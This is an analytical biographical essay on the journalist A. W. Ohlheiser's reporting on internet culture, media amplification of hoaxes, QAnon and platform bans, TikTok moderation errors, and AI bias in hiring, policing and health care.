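# A. W. Ohlheiser: a career reporting on internet culture, online harms and AI

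## Early jobs and the Washington Post, to 2020

A. W. Ohlheiser is an American journalist who writes about how people live online. They covered internet culture for the Washington Post until 2020, when they joined MIT Technology Review as a senior editor. They later wrote about technology, including artificial intelligence, for Vox. Their older articles appear under the byline Abby Ohlheiser.

Ohlheiser came to AI from reporting on hoaxes, harassment campaigns and the platforms that carry both, rather than from computer science. That background is the reason to include them in an account of public debate about AI. Most people encounter AI in online feeds, where one program picks what they see next and another may have made the picture they are looking at. How much harm a false picture does depends a good deal on who shares it and whether news coverage spreads it further, and reporters on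 online life had been writing about that for years.

### Training and first jobs

Most public information about Ohlheiser's early career comes from a short notice in Talking Biz News, a site that follows the careers of business journalists, published when Ohlheiser left the Post in 2020. It lists a bachelor's degree in American studies, religion and creative writing from Hampshire College in Massachusetts, followed by a master's in religious studies and journalism from New York University. Ohlheiser worked as a communications coordinator at Real Art Ways, an arts organisation, as a development assistant at the National Yiddish Book Center, and as an editorial assistant at NYU.

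Ohlheiser's early journalism was close in subject to their degrees. They contributed to The Revealer, an online magazine about religion and the media, and were US correspondent for The New Humanist, a British magazine of secular thought. They also wrote for Slate and became a staff writer at Atlantic Media, then the publisher of The Atlantic. Talking Biz News did not date these jobs, and its wording shows only that The New Humanist came before Atlantic Media, and Atlantic Media before the Post.

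Studying what religious communities believe, and how belief holds a group together, is some preparation for covering message boards and conspiracy theories. But it is a guess that this training led Ohlheiser to the later beat, and the notice offers no support for it beyond the list itself.

### The Intersect and its beat

No dated announcement of Ohlheiser's hiring at the Washington Post has surfaced. Their starting date and first assignment are unknown, as is the date they began writing for The Intersect, the Post's blog on internet culture. Caitlin Dewey founded the blog and was the paper's first digital culture critic, according to *Caitlin Dewey*, a biographical page from the Poynter journalism institute. She also wrote a weekly column on what was fake on the internet, which ran for 82 weeks and ended in December 2015. In late 2016 she left the beat to write about food. Ohlheiser was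 already covering the same subjects by then and may have inherited the beat from her, though only the dates suggest this.

Internet-culture reporting is journalism about how people behave, joke, organise and harm one another online, and how that affects life offline. The Columbia Journalism Review interviewed five reporters on the beat, not including Ohlheiser, for *Very Online* (2022). One, Taylor Lorenz, objected that people had long used the label "internet culture" to avoid calling her work technology reporting. Another, Ryan Broderick, said the beat combines two jobs. The first, which is close to anthropology, is trying to explain accurately to outsiders what an in-group is doing. The second, which he called systems reporting, covers the platform the group uses, the company that owns it, and that company's dealings with other companies and politicians.

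Lorenz told CJR that she kept more than thirty Instagram accounts, partly to see what a recommendation algorithm (the software that chooses which posts, groups or videos a user sees next) would show someone unlike her. Rebecca Jennings of Vox argued that infinite things are going viral at any moment, so picking out a couple of them reveals little except what turned up on the reporter's phone that day. A good story on this beat has to connect the post to something larger, and in three of Ohlheiser's pieces from 2016 the larger subject was a presidential election.

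In July of that year Ohlheiser wrote about how far Milo Yiannopoulos, an editor at the far-right site Breitbart, had to go before Twitter banned him. The ban followed a wave of abuse against the actor Leslie Jones. Content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions about which posts and accounts to remove, restrict or leave up, was already difficult. Emma Grey Ellis of Wired later told an interviewer that a toxic conversation needs moderating at some point, but that people who are cut off may grow angrier and move to worse places.

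On 25 August 2016 the Post published "Hillary Clinton's Alt-Right Speech, Annotated", by Ohlheiser and Dewey. Clinton had used the speech to tie Donald Trump's campaign to the alt-right, a loose label for white nationalists and the conspiracy theorists, anti-feminists and bored young people who had gathered around them online. "Hillary Clinton's Alt-Right Speech, Annotated" explained the references in the speech. Many Americans were hearing the term "alt-right" for the first time, and the Post needed people who already knew the message boards to help readers follow what Clinton was saying.

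The third piece, published on 9 November, the day after the election, was about how users of 4chan celebrated Trump's victory. 4chan is a message board, founded in 2003, where almost everyone posts anonymously. Its users produced much of the internet's humour and a good part of its cruelty. By 2015 a neo-Nazi website was recruiting on its politics board. Ohlheiser's headline quoted a user's boast that "we" had elected a meme as president. The posts are good evidence of how those users saw themselves, but poor evidence that 4chan got Trump elected. This gap between what users claim and what their posts can prove leads to the main difficulty of reporting on internet culture.

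### The amplification problem

Reporting on a hoax, a slur, a harassment campaign or an extremist's slogan spreads it to people who had not heard of it, even when the reporter is plainly hostile to it. The fullest treatment of this problem from these years is *The Oxygen of Amplification*, which the communications scholar Whitney Phillips (2018) wrote for the research institute Data & Society. It drew on interviews with 50 people who knew the news business from inside, including Ohlheiser, whom Phillips introduced as the Post's digital culture reporter.

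Ohlheiser told Phillips that people who want chaos or attention have every reason to "wash, rinse, and repeat the same hoaxes and tricks over and over again" if they know the press will reliably pick them up. Phillips gave an example from her own dealings with reporters. After mass shootings, 4chan users followed something like a script. They spread the same false name for the gunman, misidentified survivors, and tried to get the killer linked to their site. When reporters asked Phillips for comment, she would warn them and send links to earlier stories showing the same trick. They often played down the warning or left it out, and the trick worked again the next time.

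Manipulation works partly because newsrooms copy one another. A manipulator needs to convince only one reporter, even at a small outlet. Other outlets see the story drawing readers and write their own versions. Farhad Manjoo of the New York Times told Phillips that items from publications with very low standards could filter all the way up to his. Debunking carries risks too. A BuzzFeed reporter thought the worst case was debunking a rumour before it had really spread, because this implied that the rumour deserved an answer. Phillips also cited psychological research on how repetition makes a claim stick, even when the repetition is part of a correction.

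Many of the interviewees who listed the dangers of coverage also described the dangers of silence. They said that if they left a story alone, someone else would write it, possibly a colleague who knew nothing about 4chan and would believe what its users said. Readers who came across the rumour anyway would find nothing to counter it, and abuse that nobody described would come to seem abstract. Emanuel Maiberg of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, pointed to Gamergate, the 2014 campaign of harassment against women in the video-game industry. In his view, hardly anyone in games journalism took a stand, and the harassment got worse. He said that past a certain point, declining to cover something is itself a political statement.

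Journalists who had worked on American local papers in the 1970s and 1980s told Phillips that they used to deliberately avoid giving hate groups attention. When Barbara Barnett was sent to cover Ku Klux Klan rallies in North Carolina, she reported when and where they happened but left out the slurs and speeches. Papers could do this because the Klan had no other way to reach a large public and readers could not see what had been left out. By 2016 neither condition held, so a newspaper could still choose not to amplify a message but could no longer keep it out of public view.

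Interviews show what journalists believed and regretted, but not what their articles caused, and Phillips also cited quantitative studies. Faris, Roberts, Etling and colleagues studied election coverage and patterns of linking on Twitter, and concluded that far-right outlets helped set the national agenda in 2016, but only because large mainstream organisations relayed their material. King, Schneer and White found that when small and medium-sized outlets covered a chosen issue, public conversation about it rose by about 63 per cent. Neither result shows that any single story about trolls did damage, but together they make it hard to argue that coverage only reflects what is already happening.

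Phillips proposed a test for reporters rather than concluding that they should stop. They should first ask whether a story has passed a tipping point, meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began, and then weigh the public benefit against the harm that the article might do or help others to do. One of her interviewees had a stricter version for outright falsehoods. Under that version, a story should wait if it has not passed the tipping point, readers would neither learn something from the debunking nor be able to act on it, and dislodging the falsehood for some people is not worth the risk of entrenching it for others.

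The annotated Clinton speech is an easy case by these tests. A presidential candidate had brought the alt-right to national attention, and explaining her references helped readers. The 4chan story is harder. The election made the board's politics a legitimate subject, and readers had reason to want to know who was cheering. Yet the headline repeated the users' favourite account of events in their own words. Phillips thought that account badly flawed, because the idea that trolls had won the election lumped together very different people and gave violent bigots the excuse that they were only joking. Six days before Ohlheiser's piece, The Intersect had run one by Dewey calling trolls the election's only true winners. New York Magazine and the New Yorker had also published much the same idea before the vote.

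It would be unfair to blame one reporter for this. Phillips mostly refused to criticise individual articles, arguing that an outsider cannot tell who made which decision, and several journalists told her that editors put "troll" into headlines because the word drew readers. Jokes and threats were also harder to tell apart at the time than they later became. Phillips argued that Nazis and baiting were both present in 2016. Younger reporters who had grown up around 4chan's humour tended to take that year's swastikas for more of the same. Older colleagues, and those whom the abuse targeted, more often saw the Nazis but missed the baiting, and printed what extremists told them.

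Ohlheiser's best-known subject in 2017 was "Me Too". That October, after women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of sexual harassment and assault, the actor Alyssa Milano prompted an enormous number of posts in which women used the phrase to say that it had happened to them as well. Early attention went to Milano. On 19 October the Post published Ohlheiser's article on Tarana Burke, a community organiser who had been using the phrase for about ten years in her work with survivors of sexual violence.

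Ohlheiser was not the first to credit Burke. Zarya (2017) had done so in Fortune the day before, in *‘Me Too’ Didn’t Start With Alyssa Milano*, and the New York Times followed on 20 October. Zarya called Burke the original creator of the hashtag, which is slightly imprecise, because Burke's phrase and the work behind it were older than the hashtag's sudden fame. The Times report, *The Woman Who Created #MeToo Long Before Hashtags* (Garcia, 2017), placed the story within a wider argument about whose complaints get attention. Days before Milano's post, women had boycotted Twitter for a day after the company briefly locked the actor Rose McGowan, one of Weinstein's accusers, out of her account. Women of colour started their own campaign, which the digital strategist April Reign helped to organise.

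Millions of people can repeat a two-word hashtag without knowing where the words came from, and credit goes to whoever had the most followers when it began to spread. Here the reporter's power to amplify a story helped a person who had been overlooked on the platforms, and the facts came from a decade of organising that no trending list could have shown. Ohlheiser stayed at the Post until 2020, then left for MIT Technology Review, again to write about internet culture.

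## Conspiracy theories and TikTok at MIT Technology Review, from 2020

Ohlheiser joined MIT Technology Review in March 2020 (Roush, 2023), the month the World Health Organization declared covid-19 a pandemic. Roush also reported in *Senior editor Ohlheiser departing MIT Tech Review* that Ohlheiser had worked at the Post as a general assignment reporter and on internet culture.

Ohlheiser had a writing job at MIT Technology Review, with the title of senior editor for digital culture. A staff list from these years, in the magazine's *Our mission*, has senior editors for biomedicine, cybersecurity, AI, and climate and energy, and separate commissioning editors. "Senior editor" therefore probably meant an experienced writer with a beat, rather than someone who mostly edited other people's copy.

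Two colleagues, Will Douglas Heaven and Karen Hao, had AI as their beat. Ohlheiser covered it indirectly, by reporting on the software that social media companies use to recommend posts and enforce their rules.

### The case that it was too late to stop QAnon

QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. It began in October 2017, when an anonymous 4chan user known as "Q" claimed to have a high security clearance and started posting cryptic messages about Donald Trump's supposed fight against the ring. Q later moved to 8chan, which had even fewer rules, and then to its successor, 8kun. Followers shared the messages on mainstream platforms, where they tried to decode them and match them to the news.

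On 21 July 2020 Twitter announced a crackdown on QAnon. Zimmerman (2020) reported in *Twitter cracks down on QAnon, will ban thousands of accounts* that the company would permanently suspend accounts it knew were breaking its rules and coordinating abuse. Five days later MIT Technology Review published Ohlheiser's *It’s too late to stop QAnon with fact checks and account bans* (2020).

Before the pandemic, Ohlheiser wrote, the usual view was that a fairly small number of believers, very good at manipulating social media, spread QAnon's ideas. In 2020 the movement merged with communities that shared health misinformation (false or misleading claims, whether or not those who share them mean to deceive), and it grew quickly on Facebook. Renée DiResta, who studied online manipulation at Stanford, told Ohlheiser that QAnon had become an "omniconspiracy theory", a broad movement promoting many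 linked ideas.

Researchers already knew that belief in one conspiracy theory can lead people to accept others. Ohlheiser argued that recommendation algorithms had greatly sped this up. DiResta gave an example from 2016, when Facebook recommended groups about Pizzagate to members of anti-vaccine groups. Pizzagate, a forerunner of QAnon, accused Democrats of running a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. DiResta said the algorithm had apparently picked up a correlation among users who believed the government was hiding some secret truth, whatever the secret was.

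Campaigns use several platforms at once. People plan in a chat app, a message board or a private Facebook group, aim messages and harassment at targets on Twitter, and keep their videos on YouTube. QAnon followers used Twitter more like an advertising campaign for outsiders and organised on Facebook, especially in closed groups. A company that acts alone therefore reaches only part of the operation. When Reddit clamped down on QAnon in 2018, the movement carried on elsewhere.

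On this account, fact checks fail because belief in QAnon rests more on trust in Q than on any single claim. Followers had stayed even though many of Q's predictions had been wrong. Q kept giving them new messages to decipher and mentioned their social media posts, so they had something like a relationship with Q. Ohlheiser wrote that critical coverage and bans had done little to break that trust, and if anything had encouraged believers to think they were on to something. Brian Friedberg, a Harvard researcher who had studied the movement, said it was "absolutely" too late for the mainstream platforms to stop it after three years of nearly free access.

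Ohlheiser also interviewed Steven Hassan, a mental health counsellor who had escaped from Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. He regarded QAnon as a cult and thought relatives and friends had the best chance of getting someone out, through repeated conversations. He wanted platforms to stop leading people deeper into QAnon material and to show them accounts by former believers instead. Hassan also spoke of "mind control", an idea that many scholars of new religious movements reject. His practical advice depends on it less than he suggested, because patient contact with a trusted person may help whether or not a believer's mind has been controlled.

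The claim about algorithms is the weakest part of the argument. The Pizzagate example is good evidence of what Facebook's software showed people, but not of how many joined the groups or changed their minds as a result. By DiResta's own explanation, these users were already suspicious of the government, and some would presumably have found Pizzagate without help.

### What happened after the bans

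On 19 August Facebook took down thousands of QAnon groups, pages and accounts from its own site and Instagram. The business radio programme Marketplace noted in *Facebook shutting down QAnon accounts is a little too late* (2020) that people had warned the platforms about the movement years earlier. Facebook banned QAnon content outright on 6 October, and YouTube announced a similar ban on 15 October.

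*The Boom Before the Ban* (O'Connor, Gatewood and colleagues, 2020) is the best check on the first part of Ohlheiser's argument. It was a joint study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers analysed more than 200,000 public Facebook posts from 1 April to 11 September 2020. Terms related to QAnon appeared in over 1,000 posts a day on average, and engagement almost doubled between April and August. QAnon followers took up false claims about the origins and severity of covid-19, as well as campaigns against masks and lockdowns. They also linked their conspiracy theory to ordinary campaigns to protect children. This closely matches the merger Ohlheiser had described in July.

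But O'Connor and colleagues attributed more of the recruitment to people than Ohlheiser did. Influential users, whom they called "superspreaders", shared introductory videos with newcomers and urged them to do their own research. Content on each superspreader's personal profile had drawn at least 100,000 views. Facebook's October ban removed pages and groups with tens of thousands of members, but many personal profiles with large followings kept promoting the theory. The researchers concluded that the ban "came too late".

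That verdict needs some caution because the data end almost four weeks before the ban. They show the growth that preceded it but cannot measure its effect. They also leave out closed groups, where Ohlheiser thought much of the organising happened.

Twitter took down 7,000 QAnon accounts in its first round of bans in July, but more than 93,000 were still on the site in early October, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Twitter banished the worst QAnon accounts* (2020).

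Reddit's earlier ban supports two different conclusions. The site's largest QAnon forum had more than 70,000 members in 2018. Ohlheiser stressed that the movement shifted to other mainstream sites after the ban. The Conversation's *QAnon believers will likely outlast and outsmart Twitter's bans* agreed that many users had moved to YouTube and Facebook, but also described the ban as a success at reducing QAnon activity on Reddit. Both are right, because a ban can work for the site that imposes it while the movement continues elsewhere.

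By January 2021 more of the movement had gone to fringe sites. In an NPR report carried by the Texas station KACU (2021), Jared Holt, an extremism researcher at the Atlantic Council, feared that followers were walking into "an incubator for radicalization" among white supremacists and neo-Nazis. Some QAnon accounts had already borrowed a theory from the sovereign-citizen movement, which denies the legitimacy of the US government, and were predicting that Trump would take office on 4 March. Such changes made the bans hard to enforce because moderators had to keep learning new theories and hashtags. The researcher Mike Rothschild also told Bond (2021) that a belief is hard to ban once members of Congress and a television host like Tucker Carlson are discussing it.

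Even so, the bans changed what ordinary users saw. The Columbian's *QAnon has receded from social media but it's just hiding* reported that by July 2021 QAnon's catchphrases had become much less common on Facebook and the two companies had removed tens of thousands of accounts. But federal intelligence officials were warning that QAnon followers might commit more violence like the attack on the US Capitol that January, and at least one open supporter sat in Congress.

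Belief in QAnon is harder to track than posts about it. In a survey published in May 2021, the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) found that 15 per cent of Americans agreed with QAnon's central claim, that satanic paedophiles running a child-trafficking ring control the government, the media and finance. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, reported that 82 per cent disagreed. Fifteen per cent is a large share for such a claim, although agreeing with a survey statement takes less commitment than following Q's posts. A single survey taken after the bans also cannot show whether they raised or lowered belief.

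Ohlheiser's headline holds up well if "stop" means making the movement disappear. It holds up less well if "stop" means keeping QAnon away from people who had never gone looking for it, since the bans of late 2020 and early 2021 seem to have done a fair amount of that, and earlier ones might have done more. The July article was less blunt than its headline, as it included Friedberg's point that platforms could still limit followers' ability to recruit on Twitter.

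### A pastor in Oklahoma

In August 2020 Ohlheiser reported on how the same merger affected a church. "Evangelicals are looking for answers online. They're finding QAnon instead" is about Clark Frailey, a Baptist pastor in Oklahoma who was losing congregants during the pandemic to ideas he came to recognise as QAnon's.

Ohlheiser compared these ideas with the satanic panic of the 1980s and early 1990s, when many Americans became convinced that secret satanists were abusing children. Credulous news coverage helped spread that panic, and courts convicted day-care owners on false accusations. Evangelicals were especially receptive, and televangelists offered to teach viewers how to spot hidden satanic symbols in secular life. Ohlheiser suggested that if the panic had returned as QAnon, Facebook was now helping it spread.

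The comparison slightly complicates the July article, because the older panic reached much of the country through newspapers, television and preachers, without a recommendation algorithm. Facebook may have made the new panic spread faster and harder to see from outside, but people were drawn to the story before Facebook existed. The older panic is also an early case of the amplification problem that Ohlheiser had discussed with Whitney Phillips.

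Unsure where to turn, Frailey asked in a private Facebook group for Oklahoma Baptist pastors whether anyone else was seeing what he was. Many said yes. The pastors swapped links, and Frailey read whatever he could find. He listened to every episode of Rabbit Hole, a New York Times podcast about life moving online, and read an Atlantic article that treated QAnon, which also organised in closed Facebook groups, as a new religion.

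Hassan had hoped that people close to a believer could talk them out of their beliefs. A pastor is well placed to try, but congregants who no longer trust him can leave, as some of Frailey's did.

Pastors who reply to a question like Frailey's are probably the ones with the problem, so we can't tell from their answers how common it was. The PRRI survey that Sojourners reported on is better evidence. It counted 23 per cent of white evangelical Protestants as QAnon believers, which suggests that Ohlheiser had picked a group where the theory was unusually popular. Ohlheiser's training in religious studies may explain the choice of subject, but this is an inference.

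### TikTok's cycle of mistakes

The QAnon articles were about content that platforms left up for too long. *Welcome to TikTok's endless cycle of censorship and mistakes* (Ohlheiser, 2021) is about the opposite failure, a platform blocking people who have broken no rule.

Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator, was filling in his profile for TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which connects creators with companies seeking people to advertise their products. The form rejected phrases such as "Black Lives Matter" as inappropriate but accepted phrases supporting white supremacy. Tyler recorded this and posted it on TikTok, where two of his videos drew more than a million views each.

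TikTok replied that it had made an error, and that its filter for phrases associated with hate speech had ignored word order. The company apologised, said it was fixing the fault, and added that "Black Lives Matter" did not violate its policies. The explanation is believable, because a filter that only checks whether certain words occur together can confuse a sentence that supports a group with one that attacks it. But TikTok would probably have found the problem before Tyler did if it had tried the filter on a few profiles by Black creators.

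Ohlheiser argued that this kept happening. A moderation system makes a mistake, and the affected user complains on the same platform. If the complaint goes viral, the company apologises and corrects that mistake. Then the system makes another, and someone else has to go viral to get it fixed. A year before Tyler's videos, TikTok had apologised after posts tagged with Black Lives Matter or George Floyd's name appeared to have no views. It blamed a display fault.

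Ohlheiser noted that platforms have made it easier to report other people's abuse and rule-breaking, but when the company itself seems to be breaking its own policies, users often find that posting about it publicly is their best option. This works poorly as an appeals system because it favors people who are good at getting attention and problems that make good videos. A creator with few followers may run into the same filter and never find out why.

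Tyler's case is limited as evidence about automated moderation in general, because matching phrases is a crude method and software that analyzes a whole sentence would probably not have made this mistake. But a speaker's purpose is difficult for such software to judge too, and its errors could still fall hardest on people who write about race, which is one form of AI bias.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, later faced the harder version of the problem when TikTok penalised a video it had made to counter misinformation, as it describes in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* A video that rebuts a false claim usually has to repeat it, so a system that looks for the claim can easily catch the rebuttal. Full Fact appealed and lost. It received no meaningful explanation and could not tell whether a human moderator had watched the video. It accepted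 that automated tools speed up the work but argued that judgements like this one need people. It then published its complaint, the second step in Ohlheiser's cycle.

Viral complaints can also be wrong about the cause. In January 2026, after TikTok's US business passed to a US-based joint venture, users alleged that the platform was rejecting certain posts or showing them to fewer people. Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues concluded in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* that an outage was the likelier explanation, and they found no evidence so far of larger changes. A technical fault, a bad filter and deliberate censorship can look the same to users, and years of unexplained mistakes have given them good reason to suspect censorship.

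Ohlheiser kept covering health claims and content moderation through 2022. Their author page at MIT Technology Review Italia, which ran their work in Italian, lists articles on Russian disinformation, clinics that sold untested cancer therapies, and ivermectin, a drug falsely promoted as a covid treatment. In June 2022 they wrote about how platforms would moderate posts on abortion after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it, and in July they wrote again about how unpredictable moderation systems are. On 25 January 2023 Roush reported that Ohlheiser was leaving the magazine to freelance.

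## Vox and artificial intelligence, from 2023

After leaving MIT Technology Review in January 2023 to freelance, Ohlheiser wrote about technology for Vox, an American explanatory news site. No known announcement gives their title or their start and end dates there, and no dated source establishes where they work as of December 2026. Talking Biz News, which reported Ohlheiser's move in 2020, has also covered hires, layoffs and departures at Vox, including the layoff of the technology reporter Sara Morrison. Those reports do not name Ohlheiser, but this proves little, since a trade site can easily miss a move.

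The main article from this period is "AI automated discrimination. Here's how to spot it" (2023), a guide for readers with no technical background. It appeared in the discrimination issue of The Highlight, Vox's features section. Vox produced it with Capital B, a news organisation for Black Americans, which ran the full text on its own site without a byline. The attribution to Ohlheiser is therefore less certain than for their signed work, although the subject follows naturally from their TikTok article.

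The automated systems in Ohlheiser's earlier reporting handled other people's posts. Facebook's software recommended groups to future QAnon followers, and TikTok's filter rejected phrases in a creator's profile. By 2023, ChatGPT had introduced the general public to generative AI, which learns from large collections of examples to produce new text, images or sound. Companies were also using AI to help make decisions about people's lives outside social media. The guide covers feed sorting, chatbots, job applications, home loans and health care.

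### How bias gets into a system

AI bias occurs when an AI system treats some groups unfairly because of its data, task or design. Sasha Luccioni, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, explained in the guide that AI systems learn to recognise patterns and "will home in on the dominant patterns, whatever they are". They learn patterns that come from prejudice as easily as any others.

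Data gets the most attention. Facial recognition software that learns from photographs of mostly white people may work badly on everyone else, and a captioning program may make more mistakes with an accent missing from its recordings. More varied examples should help in both cases, but they help less when the data accurately records unfair decisions. If a company favoured men in hiring for twenty years, a system trained on complete and correct records of its decisions will still learn to favour men. The guide credits Karen Hao, Ohlheiser's former colleague at MIT Technology Review, with explaining how unrepresentative data leads to unrepresentative patterns.

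Hiding each applicant's gender can fail to remove the bias, and the guide draws on a 2019 Brookings Institution report to explain why. If the company deletes the gender field from its old applications before training the system, the CVs of the people it hired will still differ from the rest in ways that correlate with gender. For example, more of them will have male-sounding names, and fewer will list a degree from a women's college. The system learns to mark down the college because its graduates were usually rejected, and it can do this without identifying any applicant as a woman. Deleting the college as well would leave other clues, some of which are also real qualifications that the employer wants to know about. Hiding gender can even make the bias harder to find, because the company can no longer easily compare the scores of men and women.

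Two American cases show the difference between an explicit rule and a proxy, a detail that stands in for a hidden attribute. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and anyone who read the rule could see the problem. The psychologist Kornilov (2025) described a second, much less clear case in *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union, representing an autistic job applicant, complained to federal regulators about personality tests that the consulting firm Aon sold to employers. Kornilov argued that some questions, such as whether someone prefers working alone, can resemble the criteria for diagnosing autism, so an honest answer may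 lower the score of someone who never disclosed a diagnosis.

That mechanism is plausible, but the complaint is an allegation. Kornilov's article also warrants caution, because its publisher had to correct a passage about HireVue, a company that sells video-interview software. The original version claimed, without evidence, that HireVue had dropped its analysis of facial expressions after research showed that it penalised autistic people.

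The guide covers bias that comes from the task a system is given more briefly, but its account of exam software is a good example. When covid-19 closed classrooms, schools bought programs that watched students through their webcams for signs of cheating. Some popular programs failed to detect Black faces, a problem that better training photographs might have fixed. But the software could also flag blind students for irregular eye movements and neurodivergent students for pacing or fidgeting. More photographs would do little to help these students, because the schools were using the software to flag unusual movement as suspicious.

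Design is the hardest of the three to picture, and the guide names it without really working through a case. In an invented example, engineers test two captioning programs on 1,000 recordings, 900 with a common accent and 100 with a rare one. The first program gets 38 recordings wrong, 18 with the common accent and 20 with the rare one. The second gets 36 wrong, 9 with the common accent and 27 with the rare one. A training method that counts only total mistakes will select the second program, although it fails speakers with the rare accent more often. The law professor Overton (2025) argued more generally in *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* that many models handle diversity mathematically, by defaulting to averages or dominant patterns, and so often miss the needs of smaller groups.

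### Crime records and risk scores

The most serious example in the guide comes from criminal justice. American courts have used software to score how likely a person is to commit another crime, and the scores influence sentences and parole. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that such software learns from records of the people the police caught, so places with fewer police will appear to have less crime.

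In another invented example, two districts each have 100 offenders per 1,000 residents. Police patrol the first heavily and record 50 of every 100 offenders there, but only 10 of every 100 in the second. The true rate is 10 per cent in both districts, but because of the difference in policing, the recorded rate is 5 per cent in the first and 1 per cent in the second. A system trained on these records therefore rates residents of the first district as five times as risky.

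A routine accuracy check would miss the error. If patrols stay the same, police will again record about five times as many offenders in the first district next year, and the predictions will look correct. If commanders respond to the scores by moving officers to that district, the gap may widen. If police then recorded 60 offenders there and 8 in the other district, the first would look seven and a half times as risky, even though people's behavior hadn't changed.

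The example works because it assumes equal offending, which nobody could learn from the records. Real districts may differ in both crime and policing, and separating the two takes other evidence, such as surveys of victims. Conitzer's argument shows that we can't tell from arrest data alone which differences in risk scores are real, not that all of them are false. He also noted that the data includes false convictions, so some people in it committed no crime.

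Police use of facial recognition also causes errors. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man in front of his family and held him overnight because of a faulty face match. According to guidance from the University of Michigan (2026), this was the first known wrongful arrest of its kind.

### The dispute over remedies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was the optimist in the guide. He had told the news site Rest of World that early systems reinforced bias but that models could help reduce it. "I think we can now explain that we want a model to be unbiased," he said, and he thought the model was "pretty good at that".

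Work from 2025 gives reasons to doubt that explaining is enough. Kornilov cited research by Sam Brandsen at Duke University, who found that language models rated a statement that the speaker was autistic as more negative than a statement that the speaker robbed banks. This result measures associations between phrases, and a model with bad associations might still assess an applicant fairly if its developers had trained it to. The harder case for Altman is the applicant who never mentions autism, because a model can answer every direct question about autistic people politely and still mark applicants down for habits and turns of phrase that tend to go with the condition.

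An instruction to be unbiased also doesn't specify what counts as unbiased. In the policing example, a system could match the records perfectly or treat the two districts alike, but not both. Overton cited research that treats designing AI for people with differing values as an unsolved problem, and wrote that technologists had only recently begun to acknowledge such flaws. Neither he nor Kornilov measured whether models have become less biased since 2023, so Altman may be right about the direction of change. But their work casts doubt on his suggestion that telling the model what we want largely solves the problem.

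Kornilov was fairly optimistic about the technology. He described several ways to look for hidden bias without collecting applicants' medical records. One is to change a single detail, such as whether a tenant pays the rent on the 1st or the 5th of the month, and see whether the risk score changes. Another is to train a second model to predict from the first model's scores who has a disability. If its predictions are accurate, the scores contain information about disability that they probably should not contain. A third is to group people by how they use the software, for instance by rapid typing or irregular clicking, and compare how the groups fare.

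He called these methods mature and ready to use, which seems too generous. The second model has to learn from some people whose disabilities are known, so somebody must still collect that information. The third method can find a group with worse results, but Kornilov treated worse results as proof of discrimination, when the groups might differ in something that matters for the job. Passing all three tests would not prove a system fair, because each checks for only one kind of problem.

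Luccioni questioned whether AI belongs in some tasks at all. Companies were offering generative AI to doctors to cut paperwork. A doctor who writes up a case has a chance to notice a mistake, even though taking notes doesn't require a medical degree. "Say that ChatGPT writes down the wrong prescription, and someone dies," she said. She found no mechanism for holding anyone accountable when that happened, and a company could launch a virtual therapist without any certification. Three years later, the University of Michigan guidance still described AI tools in health care as generally outside the regulation that often applies to other medical devices.

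Luccioni's objection would stand even if Altman's hopes came true, because an unbiased note-taking program can still write down the wrong drug. But tired doctors also make errors in their notes, and the guide does not compare their errors with the software's. Whether to keep AI out of the task depends partly on that comparison and partly on whether the person who signs the notes has really read them.

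Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, wanted regulation. She had told the Guardian that without external pressure "companies are not just going to self-regulate". Conitzer asked for audits and transparency, especially for systems that make important decisions, because many of them are closed to public scrutiny. His proposal partly depends on hers, since a company has little reason to open a proprietary system unless a law or a large customer requires it. The policing example also shows that an audit would need more than the arrest records, because an auditor who had only those would pass the system.

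### Where US rules stand

The federal government was moving towards Gebru's position when the guide appeared. The EEOC issued guidance on AI in hiring in May 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, according to the law review article *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, now archived, had defined algorithmic discrimination to include unjustified effects on a protected group as well as unjustified differences in treatment. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April he told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects.

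The older civil-rights laws still apply. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that falls much harder on one group can be illegal even if nobody intended it. The doctrine is awkward to apply to AI because a plaintiff normally has to identify the practice that caused the harm, and Kornilov asked where the rule is in a neural network with millions of parameters. He looked to states and cities instead. New York City already required audits of hiring software, but only for race and gender. By July 2025, the New York State Senate had passed a broader bill covering employment, education, housing and health care.

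Olivia David, a doctoral student, wrote the University of Michigan guidance in March 2026 for state officers who take discrimination complaints. She judged that federal law was insufficient and that enforcement was lagging. Officers also had no reliable way to tell whether AI was involved in a case, so she gave them questions to ask the person complaining: whether a chatbot handled any of the application, whether the employer asked for recorded video answers or used computer games as a test, and whether the landlord explained the basis of the decision.

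These are sensible questions because an applicant can answer them without seeing the software. David also listed grammatical errors and unusual word choices as possible signs that AI wrote a message, but these clues are weaker because people make grammatical errors too, particularly in a second language. The guide had already mentioned a study that found tools for detecting ChatGPT's writing might wrongly flag work by non-native English speakers.

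### Chatbots and generated content

Conitzer thought that chatbots would give bias more ways to reach people. If a traveller asked one which sights to see and which neighbourhood was good to stay in, he said in the guide, the answers "could have real business implications for real people". This is close to the recommendation problem in Ohlheiser's QAnon article, but a social media feed shows users many posts and who wrote them, while a chatbot may name one neighbourhood without mentioning the alternatives or whose opinions it learned from.

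Voice assistants had shown some of what could go wrong with AI. Speech recognition often failed to understand Black speakers and people whose first language was not English. Many users could stop using Siri or Alexa, but some disabled people relied on them.

AI-generated content is also relevant to the hoaxes and impersonation that Ohlheiser had covered at the Post. Overton described a campaign from about 2016 to 2019, carried out without generative AI, in which extremists who were not Black set up accounts posing as Black users. They joined a discussion of "Blaxit", the idea of Black Americans leaving the country, and made a logo and memes so that it would look like a growing movement. One of them compared the campaign to "catfishing an entire race".

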